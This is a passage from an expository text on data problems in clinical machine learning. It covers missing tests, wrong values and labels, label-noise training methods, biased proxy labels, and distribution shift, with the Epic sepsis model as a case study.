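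Each side's evidence is incomplete. The studies that found a benefit trained and tested their models on the same hospitals in the same years, so they show that ordering patterns are informative while ordering habits stay the same. The warnings rest on a sound mechanism and on examples of changed habits, but neither Gao and colleagues nor Agniel and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when ordering changes. The cancer study hints at such a loss. Its infection predictions were among those that worsened most when the researchers removed early diagnoses, and they also transferred less well to American data than its kidney and metabolic predictions. This could be because the model had partly learned when German doctors suspect an infection, but differences in how hospitals record infections could produce the same result.

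Even when ordering habits stay the same, the predictions of a model that relies on test orders reflect what the doctor already suspects. The model may score well in a retrospective test and still give the doctor who ordered the 4 am blood count no new information. If staff start ordering tests in response to the model's alerts, those alerts also change the ordering pattern the model depends on.

### When each method is safe

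No method is safe for every kind of gap, and the purpose of the model matters as much as the data.

| Method | Reasonable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filling | Gaps are few and unrelated to illness | Untested healthy patients receive the average of sicker, tested ones |
| Last value carried forward | The measurement changes slowly and the last test is recent | Recovering patients keep values from their worst days |
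| Missing indicators | The model runs where its developers trained it, and ordering is stable | A new testing policy changes what a gap means |
| Multiple imputation | Other recorded data explain the gaps, and the analyst needs honest uncertainty | Large errors if gaps depend on both the unseen value and the outcome |
| GRU-D | Measurements are frequent and tend to return to normal | Chronic patients drift towards the population average, and the mask contains ordering habits |
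| Masked autoencoding | Many unlabelled records are available, and datasets contain different tests | Ordering habits remain in the pattern of inputs |
| Recovery from the chart | A diagnosis clearly implies the missing result | Only abnormal results come back |

Developers have to apply any method for handling missing data to a new patient exactly as they did in training, using only the data available at that moment. Many do not report how they would do this. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 earlier models for the same catheter infections. For 11 of them, the developers reported neither the amount of missing data nor how they handled it.

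A model without missingness indicators can still depend on test-ordering habits, since filled values, timestamps and token counts can all reveal them. Developers can estimate this dependence by training a second model on only the mask, which records which values are present but not the test results themselves. If the second model's AUROC is close to the full model's, ordering decisions can account for most of the performance, and developers have reason to re-evaluate the full model after a change in testing policy before anyone relies on it again.

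## Wrong values and wrong labels

A recorded value can still be wrong. For example, a nurse may enter a weight in pounds in a field meant for kilograms, or a coder may give a patient with bronchitis the code for pneumonia. An error in an input gives the model false information about that patient. An error in a label trains the model to give wrong answers if it is in the training data, and distorts the measured performance if it is in the test data.

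### Errors in the inputs

Some laboratories report creatinine in mg/dL and others in µmol/L, and 1 mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose 990 of a hospital's 1,000 results are in mg/dL, with an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The other ten come from healthy patients at a clinic that uses µmol/L, and each appears in the data as 88.4.

Engineers usually standardize inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The ten errors raise the average to 1.87 and the standard deviation to 8.7. This shrinks the gap between a healthy creatinine of 1.0 and a dangerous 3.0 from 6.7 standard deviations to 0.23. With 1% of the values wrong, the network has difficulty telling the other 99% apart. A model that instead receives each value as a token for one of ten equal-sized groups is less affected, because the errors only add ten healthy patients to the highest group.

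**Plausibility limits** catch errors of this size. Penev and colleagues list thresholds and sets of logic rules among the remedies for implausible data. A typical procedure goes like this:

1. For each variable, clinicians set the lowest and highest values that a living patient could have. Limits based on the spread of the data would remove the sickest patients.
2. A program looks for values outside the limits that a known mistake would explain. A creatinine of 88 is impossible in mg/dL but normal in µmol/L, so the program converts it.
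3. It marks the remaining impossible values as missing. Moving them to the nearest limit would turn a typing error into a critically ill patient.
4. It compares entries with each other. A date of birth has to precede the date of treatment, for example.
5. Engineers count the rejected values by ward and month, since a sudden rise may point to a new device or a software change.

Limits on allowed values miss errors that produce a possible value, such as 154 entered in the kilogram field for a man who weighs 154 pounds. Only a comparison with his earlier weights reveals that mistake. Staff can also spread such an error by copying old notes into new ones.

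A wrong time can do more damage than a wrong value. Coders assign diagnosis codes after discharge, and hospital databases often attach them to the stay without a time. If an engineer stamps them with the time of admission, the input to a model meant to predict pneumonia at admission will include the diagnosis itself. The model will score almost perfectly on old records and fail on the ward, where the code doesn't exist yet. A lactate result stamped too early would give the model only a slight advantage.

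Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, guarded against such leaks. Their model, RAVEN, forecasts the first occurrence of seven diseases, including dementia and heart failure. The researchers excluded a test case if the patient's history already contained any code defining the disease, or if the disease appeared within a year after the prediction. The one-year gap serves the same purpose as the 90-day exclusion in the German cancer study.

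### Pulse oximeters

An instrument's readings can also be plausible and correctly timed but wrong more often for one group of patients than for another. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen saturation from how much of each gets through, but skin pigment also absorbs some of the light.

Sjoding and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), compared oximeter readings of oxygen saturation with measurements from arterial blood taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, when the oximeter read between 92% and 96%, a range that usually reassures staff, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of measurements in Black patients and 3.6% in White patients. In a second group, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

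No plausibility limit will flag an oxygen reading of 94%. A model that relies on such readings will underestimate the danger to patients whose low oxygen the device missed, which happens more often with Black patients. Engineers could estimate a correction by comparing the device's readings with blood samples, but staff draw arterial blood mainly from patients they are worried about, so the paired measurements may not represent other patients.

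The problem is harder to detect if the label depends on the same device. If developers define respiratory failure as an oximeter reading under 90%, the patients whom the oximeter misses also count as healthy in the test data, so the model appears equally accurate for both groups.

### How labels are made

Few datasets have labels that a doctor assigned for research. Most developers derive them from something already in the record.

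**Billing codes** are the cheapest source of labels. *Validity of Heart Failure Diagnoses in Administrative Databases* (McCormick, Lacaille and colleagues, 2014) pooled 11 studies that had checked these codes against a reference standard. The codes missed about a quarter of patients with heart failure (sensitivity 75.3%) and wrongly flagged 3.2% of patients without it (specificity 96.8%).

Rules that label patients from their records combine several kinds of entry. Kho, Hayes and colleagues (2012) used diagnosis codes, drugs and laboratory results to identify type 2 diabetes for a genetic study that drew on the record systems of several American institutions. Clinicians who reviewed charts confirmed 98% of the rule's cases and 100% of its controls. These figures are high partly because the rule left out patients who fitted neither definition, but a model in daily use has to score those patients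 too. Some conditions, such as sepsis, have no agreed definition to check a rule against.

**Text mining** supplies the labels for most large X-ray collections. CheXpert, a Stanford dataset, has 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program searched the radiologists' reports for 14 findings and classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. Researchers must then choose how to treat uncertain mentions, such as "cannot exclude pneumonia". Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, followed standard practice and counted them as absent, which labels some sick patients as healthy. Reports are also incomplete, since radiologists leave out findings that are old or irrelevant to the doctor's question.

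**Human graders** label many smaller image sets, and their skill varies. The retinal dataset DRTiD has 3,100 photographs from community screening for diabetic eye disease. Each has one grade from community healthcare workers and another from a consensus of experts, so researchers can train on the workers' grades and test on the experts' grades.

### What label errors do to a test score

The AUROC compares a random patient recorded as positive with a random patient recorded as negative. Suppose a fraction a of the recorded positives are really negative, a fraction b of the recorded negatives are really positive, and the errors occur independently of the patient's features within each true class. Let A be the true AUROC. Each pair then falls into one of four cases. The last column uses a = 0.20 and b = 0.03.

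| Recorded positive is really | Recorded negative is really | Chance that the recorded positive scores higher | Share of pairs | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | A | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 0.776 |
| positive | positive | 0.5 | (1 − a)b | 0.024 |
| negative | negative | 0.5 | a(1 − b) | 0.194 |
| negative | positive | 1 − A | ab | 0.006 |

Multiplying each chance by its share and adding the four products gives

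observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

If a model's true AUROC is 0.90, errors in the test labels lower the observed value to 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.40 = 0.808, which makes a good model look mediocre. This formula follows from a general result proved in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019).

Developers who know a and b can reverse the formula to recover the true AUROC by subtracting 0.5 from the observed AUROC, dividing by (1 − a − b) and adding 0.5 again. Even a perfect model would score only 0.885 on these labels. If a model scores well above that, either the estimates of a and b are wrong or the errors are not random, and the model may have learned to predict them. Random errors do not change which of two models scores higher as long as a + b is below 1, but they shrink the gap between them. A true difference of 0.05 appears as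 0.039, so a study needs more patients to detect it.

Both a and b are shares of the recorded groups, as are the error rates in *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), so they depend on how common the disease is. Suppose the heart failure codes have the same sensitivity and specificity in every population. If 10% of patients have heart failure, 28% of the coded patients do not have it, and 3% of the uncoded patients do. If only 2% have it, 68% of the coded patients do not. A model with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.78 in the first population and 0.63 in the second.

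*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the highest AUROC that any model could reach on a task. Its estimators use soft labels, which are probabilities instead of a yes or no, and can handle some corruption in these labels. But they assume a simple model of the corruption and do not cover errors that depend on the patient in arbitrary ways.

### When errors depend on the patient

In practice, label errors are rarely random. For example, two clinics might each have 500 patients, 100 of whom have heart failure. Doctors at the first clinic record the condition in 90 of those 100 patients, while doctors at the second record it in only 50. Neither clinic records it in patients who do not have it. A model that uses only the patient's clinic, and gives everyone at the first clinic the higher score, has a true AUROC of 0.5 because heart failure is equally common at both. Measured against the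 recorded labels, its AUROC is 0.58.

A model trained on systematically wrong labels learns the errors. Training lowers the loss on recorded labels, so any feature that predicts who receives a diagnosis is useful, even if it does not predict who is ill. If the test set has the same errors, the model scores higher by reproducing them. More data with the same errors does not help, because the model only learns their pattern more accurately.

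*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have no direct relevance to stroke but indicate that a person uses a lot of health care, and such people probably also have more opportunities to be diagnosed with stroke.

Not every patient-dependent error ruins a ranking. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, worked out when a model trained on wrong labels can still order patients correctly. Write η for a patient's true probability of disease, r₁ for the chance that the record misses the disease in a patient like this, and r₀ for the chance that it wrongly reports it. The probability of a positive label is

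recorded probability = (1 − r₁)η + r₀(1 − η)

Suppose one patient has a true risk of 30% and another has a true risk of 40%. If the first patient's label has a 40% chance of being wrong, whether or not the outcome occurs, the probability of a positive label is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%. If the second patient's label is always right, their probability of a positive label stays at 40%, and a model that fits the labels perfectly wrongly ranks the first patient as higher risk.

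Menon and colleagues proved that patients stay in the same order of risk if label errors are most frequent near a 50% risk and become rarer towards both extremes. The proof also requires a condition on how the two error rates differ, plenty of data and a flexible enough model. This error pattern fits doctors who make mistakes on hard cases, but not the two clinics, where the error depends on the address.

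Label errors disrupt thresholds more easily than rankings. If both kinds of error have the same chance f for a given patient, and f is below 0.5, a true risk above t corresponds to a recorded probability above t + f(1 − 2t). A threshold of 50% is unaffected, but a hospital that wants an alert at a true risk of 20% would need a cut-off of 26% for patients with f = 0.1 and 38% for patients with f = 0.3. Hospitals seldom know a patient's f, so they can't reliably make this correction.

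### Cost as a proxy for need

A label can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented the best-known case in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm in this study used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the next year. The health system treated the predicted cost as a measure of need.

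The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared the scores with the patients' later costs and with their health, measured by active chronic conditions and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse diabetes than White patients with the same score.

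The algorithm passed the usual test, since its cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and White patients. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The bias arose because, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in care. In a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

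They then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
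| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the models' ability to find costly or sick patients changed much less. Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little. The patients who joined were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each level of the score.

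The manufacturer confirmed the finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study did not follow patients to see whether their care improved. The count of chronic conditions also comes from recorded diagnoses, so if Black patients see doctors less often, both the count and the new label probably miss some of their illness.

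Later work turned the case into general advice. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints the study with a 2020 comment by Kusner and Loftus, who want developers to draw explicit causal diagrams that include access to care. The 2022 bias checklist uses the term "label bias" for the fault and includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. It was piloted on models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days. No method for cleaning labels would have found the fault in the cost algorithm, because the recorded costs were correct.

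### Combining several labelling rules

When the target is right but each source of labels for it is unreliable, developers can combine the sources. Ratner, Bach and colleagues made this approach popular with *Snorkel* (2017), a system that uses how often labeling rules agree to estimate how accurate each one is, without any correct labels.

Take three rules for diabetes: a diagnosis code, a high haemoglobin A1c and a mention in the notes. Suppose the code and the test agree for 74% of patients, the code and the notes for 66%, and the test and the notes for 62%. Assume that each rule is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients and that the rules make their mistakes independently. If a rule is right with probability p, write c = 2p − 1. For any two rules, the product of their c values equals twice their agreement minus 1:

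c(code) × c(test) = 0.48

c(code) × c(notes) = 0.32

c(test) × c(notes) = 0.24

Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third gives c(code)² = 0.64, so c(code) is 0.8 and the code is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for the test and 70% for the notes.

The system can now weigh the votes. If 10% of patients have diabetes, the odds start at 1 to 9. A patient with the code and a high test but no mention in the notes has odds of 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 × 0.8/0.2 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, or a probability of 63%. The network trains on this probability instead of a yes-or-no label.

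The weak point is the assumption that the two rules make errors independently. Hospital coders read the notes before they assign codes, so a mistake in a note often reappears in the code. The rules then agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the system overestimates their accuracy.

### Training on labels with errors

**Loss correction** leaves the labels alone and changes how training uses them. It needs an error matrix, which lists for each true class the chance of each recorded label. The heart failure codes give this matrix:

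| True state | Code present | Code absent |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.753 | 0.247 |
| No heart failure | 0.032 | 0.968 |

For each patient, the network outputs a probability of heart failure, say 0.9. The training program uses the matrix to convert this into a probability that the code is present: 0.9 × 0.753 + 0.1 × 0.032 = 0.68. It then calculates the loss against the recorded code. If the code is absent, the loss is −ln(0.32), or 1.14, whereas without the correction it would be −ln(0.1), or 2.30. The correction makes the loss smaller because patients with heart failure often have no code for it. After training, the hospital uses the network's output of 0.9 without converting it. *Learning from Label Proportions* describes another version, which rewrites the loss so that the effect of the errors cancels out on average.

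Developers can estimate the matrix by reviewing a sample of charts or by running a program on the noisy data. Either way, using a single matrix means assuming that all patients with the same true state face the same risk of error, which was false for the two clinics.

Some losses work without a matrix. Charoenphakdee and colleagues showed that if the losses for a score and for its opposite always add up to the same constant, training for the best AUROC on noisy labels leads to the same model as training on correct ones, again assuming the errors are random. The usual loss lacks this property. With losses that have it, the model's scores no longer translate into probabilities, so a hospital can use them to rank patients but not as calibrated risks.

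**Confident learning**, a method from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), searches for the individual labels that are probably wrong:

1. Developers split the data into parts and predict each patient's probabilities with a model trained on the other parts, so that no model has seen the label it is checking.
2. For each class, they average the predicted probability of that class over the patients recorded in it. Say this is 0.7 for pneumonia and 0.9 for no pneumonia.
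3. They flag a patient whose probability for a different class reaches that class's average. An uncoded patient with a pneumonia probability of 0.85 is a suspected missed case. A coded patient with a probability of 0.05 is a suspected false one, because 0.95 for no pneumonia exceeds 0.9. A coded patient at 0.4 reaches neither average and keeps the label.
4. They remove the flagged patients or send them to an expert, and train the final model on what remains.

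The method finds labels that don't fit the general pattern in the data. If the wrong labels form that pattern, as at the second clinic, the model's predictions match them and the method flags few. It can also flag a correct label as an error when the patient has a rare form of a disease.

### Tests on medical images

Ma and colleagues compared ten methods for handling noisy labels against plain training on seven sets of medical images. They introduced label errors into some of the sets, and three contained real errors: DRTiD, the retinal set Kaggle DR+ and CheXpert.

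An experiment on PathMNIST, a set of colon tissue images in nine classes, shows how networks pick up wrong labels. With random errors in the training labels at a rate of 50%, plain training reached a peak accuracy of 93.8% on correct test labels, but accuracy fell to 52.3% by the last few rounds. The network first learned what the images in each class have in common, then memorized the individual wrong labels.

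Several methods exploit this order. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and each passes the other only the images with the smallest losses, since wrong labels tend to produce large losses early in training. DISC selects images by the network's confidence and relabels some of the others. VolMinNet estimates an error matrix, and SCE adds to the loss a second term that tolerates wrong labels better. The table gives percentage accuracies in the last rounds of training. The simulated errors in the first column depended on the image.

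| Method | PathMNIST, 50% simulated errors | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.5 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| VolMinNet | 54.0 | 47.5 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DISC | 82.1 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 31.4 |
| DISC as modified by Ma and colleagues | – | 57.2 | 68.5 | 40.7 |

Co-teaching, a method for training on mislabeled data, gained 30 points when the label errors were simulated but did worse than plain training on all three datasets with real label errors. Across the ten methods and these three datasets, 22 of 30 results were below plain training.

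Rare classes explain much of the failure. A network learns them slowly, so their correctly labelled images also have large losses, and Co-teaching discards them. On a set of skin images with 20% simulated errors, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes and then recognized no test images from either class. On DRTiD it failed completely on the two most severe of the five grades, whose patients a screening programme most needs to find. Co-teaching must also be given the share of wrong labels in advance, which clinics rarely know.

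The simulation was probably too easy as well. Ma and colleagues used a method that chooses each wrong label based on the image but sets the probability of an error at random, whereas real graders make more mistakes on ambiguous images.

The researchers modified DISC to set a separate selection threshold for each class and use a more tolerant loss. In the last rounds of training, the modified DISC beat plain training on all three real datasets. Stopping plain training earlier removes part of that advantage. When the researchers chose the stopping point with a validation set that also contained errors, plain training reached 59.4% on DRTiD and the modified DISC reached 58.2%. On CheXpert, the modified DISC still led, 41.2% to 34.3%.

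*Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (October 2026) presents a method with the same weakness on realistic errors. The method replaces the last part of an image network with a small quantum circuit, whose settings are trained like weights. At random error rates of 30% or more, it beat three other methods on all six datasets. At 50%, it scored 89.8% on PathMNIST, compared with 58.0% for the best competitor. The paper does not claim that the method beats the others when errors depend on the image. The circuit can produce only smooth patterns, so it cannot fit scattered mistakes, but it can learn image-dependent errors because they partly follow the real boundaries between classes.

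Even the result on random errors needs a caveat, because Ma and colleagues reached 93.0% on the same dataset at the same error rate with a plain network. They used a noisy validation set to decide when to stop training. The two experiments may differ in image size and other settings, but any new method should have to beat early stopping.

### Expert review of the test set

Developers need some labels they trust to tell whether any of these methods worked. Correcting a whole training set is usually too expensive, so they concentrate on the test set. In CheXpert, for example, eight radiologists independently labelled the test images, while the training labels came from text mining.

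If the test set is too large to check in full, reviewers can estimate a and b for the AUROC formula from a sample. They might check 200 recorded positives and 200 recorded negatives, chosen at random, without seeing the model's predictions. At least two reviewers should judge each patient, with a third to settle disagreements. If 6 of the 200 recorded negatives turn out to be positive, the estimate of b is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 6%. The reviewers should also compare error rates between clinics and groups of patients, because the formula does not hold if the rates depend on features that the model can use.

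Reviewing only the patients for whom the model and the record disagree takes less work, but it inflates the model's score. Reviewers correct the wrong labels that counted against the model and miss the wrong labels that it matched.

Adding reviewers to a chart review also does not supply information missing from the chart. If a patient has heart failure but was never tested for it, the chart may contain no trace of it, and every expert will agree on the wrong label. To measure this kind of error, researchers have to re-examine a random sample of patients, including those their doctors consider healthy.

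## Differences between hospitals and changes over time

A model trained on accurate values and correct labels can still fail at another hospital, or at the same hospital a few years later. The cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers measure the effect by external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a site that supplied none of its training data. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, because early treatment saves lives and many hospitals use software to detect it.

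### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for a patient's inputs, such as age and test results, and Y for the outcome.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the distribution of patients' inputs, P(X), while the risk for any given inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a cancer centre might adopt a network trained at a community hospital. Many cancer patients have very few white blood cells after chemotherapy, but the training data included few such patients. The network's predictions for them are therefore unreliable, even if the same test results carry the same risk at both hospitals.

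**Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while patients with the outcome look the same at both hospitals, as do patients without it. For example, 7% of patients at a referral hospital may have sepsis, compared with 2% at a city hospital that treats many minor injuries. The table shows a model that, at both hospitals, flags 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those without it (its specificity).

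| Per 1,000 patients | Referral hospital | City hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 56 | 16 |
| False alerts | 93 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 56 of 149, or 38% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The model's predicted risks also become too high at the city hospital. If nothing else has changed, engineers can correct them without retraining. They convert each risk to odds and multiply by the ratio of the two hospitals' overall odds of sepsis:

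new odds = old odds × (0.02 / 0.98) / (0.07 / 0.93)

A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.43. The formula turns this into 0.12, or a risk of about 10%.

**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), beyond what a change in frequency explains. It can occur between services of the same institution. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared nine such services. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. C-reactive protein and the white blood cell count, which doctors routinely use to detect infection, did not separate septic from other patients in some services. Only lactate was associated with sepsis in all nine. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so differences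 in service size may explain part of the contrast.

The three kinds usually occur together. For example, a referral hospital has sicker patients, more sepsis and different testing habits. Differences in scanners and laboratory equipment also affect the data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented case of a model that did worse at new hospitals is the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. It is a logistic regression that scores every patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic developed it on data from three health care organizations, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Although the model is not a deep network, the case is relevant to deep learning because the problems came from the patients and the labels, which a neural network would also have learned from.

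In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at their own medical centre. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported in Epic's documentation. At the alert threshold they used, the model identified a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers disagreed about what the sepsis model should have predicted. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, objected that Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, although billing habits differ between hospitals and departments. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this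 way learns to predict when doctors recognize sepsis, and doctors miss some cases. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before real use, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold affects the number of false alerts but cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Local tuning might have raised the AUROC.

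The timing of predictions matters as much as the definition. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalizations at the same centre, each time counting only the predictions made before a different point.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
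| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff ordered any test or treatment that suggests sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. The first version of the model uses antibiotics as an input, so doctors' own suspicions accounted for much of its apparent accuracy. The AUROC of 0.47 in the last row is no better than chance, although this test is harsh because the model has less data early in a stay and a lactate order does not prove that anyone had recognized sepsis.

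Results from other hospitals varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model, covering 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, and its 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, does not overlap Epic's range. Nine of the results came from one hospital network and ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest of these came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12% of patients. An analysis of this network, summarized in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also linked poor performance to having more patients with cancer and more patients with several conditions.

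The average deserves little weight because Patel and colleagues estimate that 99.7% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between sites and studies rather than chance. The other two results also come from the same Michigan centre in overlapping years. Not all of Epic's models transferred poorly. The company's index of general deterioration had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 at outside hospitals, almost the same as Epic's own figure of 0.80.

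### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It sums the outputs of many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records before using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, immediately after each switched it on. They compared the health systems at whatever score threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases.

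| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The researchers suggest that the new model does best on infections patients already have when they arrive at the emergency department, which are easier to predict than those that develop during a complicated stay. Label shift also affected the results at MetroHealth. It had a higher AUROC than Oregon and fewer false alarms among patients without sepsis, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct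 because sepsis was less common there.

All four systems had tuned the model to their own data, so the study cannot separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of local tuning. It also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

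The definition of sepsis still affects the model's measured performance. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in New England. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for Medicare's quality reports, 0.89 with the one common in research and 0.85 with the CDC's. The patients and predictions were identical, so the 0.09 range came entirely from the choice of definition. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently can therefore report different AUROCs even if the model works equally well at both.

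### How much accuracy models lose elsewhere

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found 572 studies of machine learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Researchers had tested only 84 of these models at a hospital outside the development data. The AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospitals than in the original data. It fell by more than 0.05 in about half the studies, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.391 to a gain of 0.140.

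Based on earlier work, Rockenschaub and colleagues had expected a larger average drop. They suggest several reasons for caution. Developers who test their models at other hospitals may have designed them to work there, so the majority of models, which have not been tested this way, could do worse. The tests also had little variety, since 83% of the studies used MIMIC or eICU, the two large American datasets. A change in AUROC can reflect both the model's failure to transfer and how difficult the new patients are to predict. The team recommends also training a model on the new hospital's data to show what performance was achievable there.

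In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) trained deep networks to predict sepsis six hours ahead, using 216,536 intensive care stays from eICU, MIMIC-IV and the Swiss collection HiRID. They first converted all three datasets to the same 48 hourly measurements and the same definition of sepsis.

The researchers summarized each measurement by its mean, variance, minimum and maximum. Even after this conversion, 18 to 29 of the 48 measurements differed significantly in all four, depending on which two collections they compared. With so many stays, even tiny differences become statistically significant, so their size is more informative. Seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount between the two American collections, compared with 16 between eICU and HiRID and 18 between MIMIC-IV and HiRID. Differences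 in reporting were probably one cause. Values for band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one collection and from 0 to 10% in the others.

The table gives AUROCs for convolutional networks, which pass small filters along the time series. It compares a network imported from another site with networks trained on the new site's own patient stays.

| Trained on | Tested on | Imported network | Local network, 5% of local stays | Local network, all local stays |
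|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | HiRID | 0.676 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| eICU | HiRID | 0.689 | 0.567 | 0.748 |
| HiRID | MIMIC-IV | 0.665 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| HiRID | eICU | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.702 |

The imported networks scored 0.06 to 0.09 lower than networks trained on all the local data. When only 5% of the local stays were available (about 1,200 in HiRID), importing a network usually worked better than training one from scratch. In the last row, the Swiss network scored 0.748 on Swiss data and 0.610 on eICU, a drop of 0.138. A network trained locally on eICU reached only 0.702, so about a third of the drop reflects harder data and the rest reflects poor transfer.

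### Septic shock in Boston and Amsterdam

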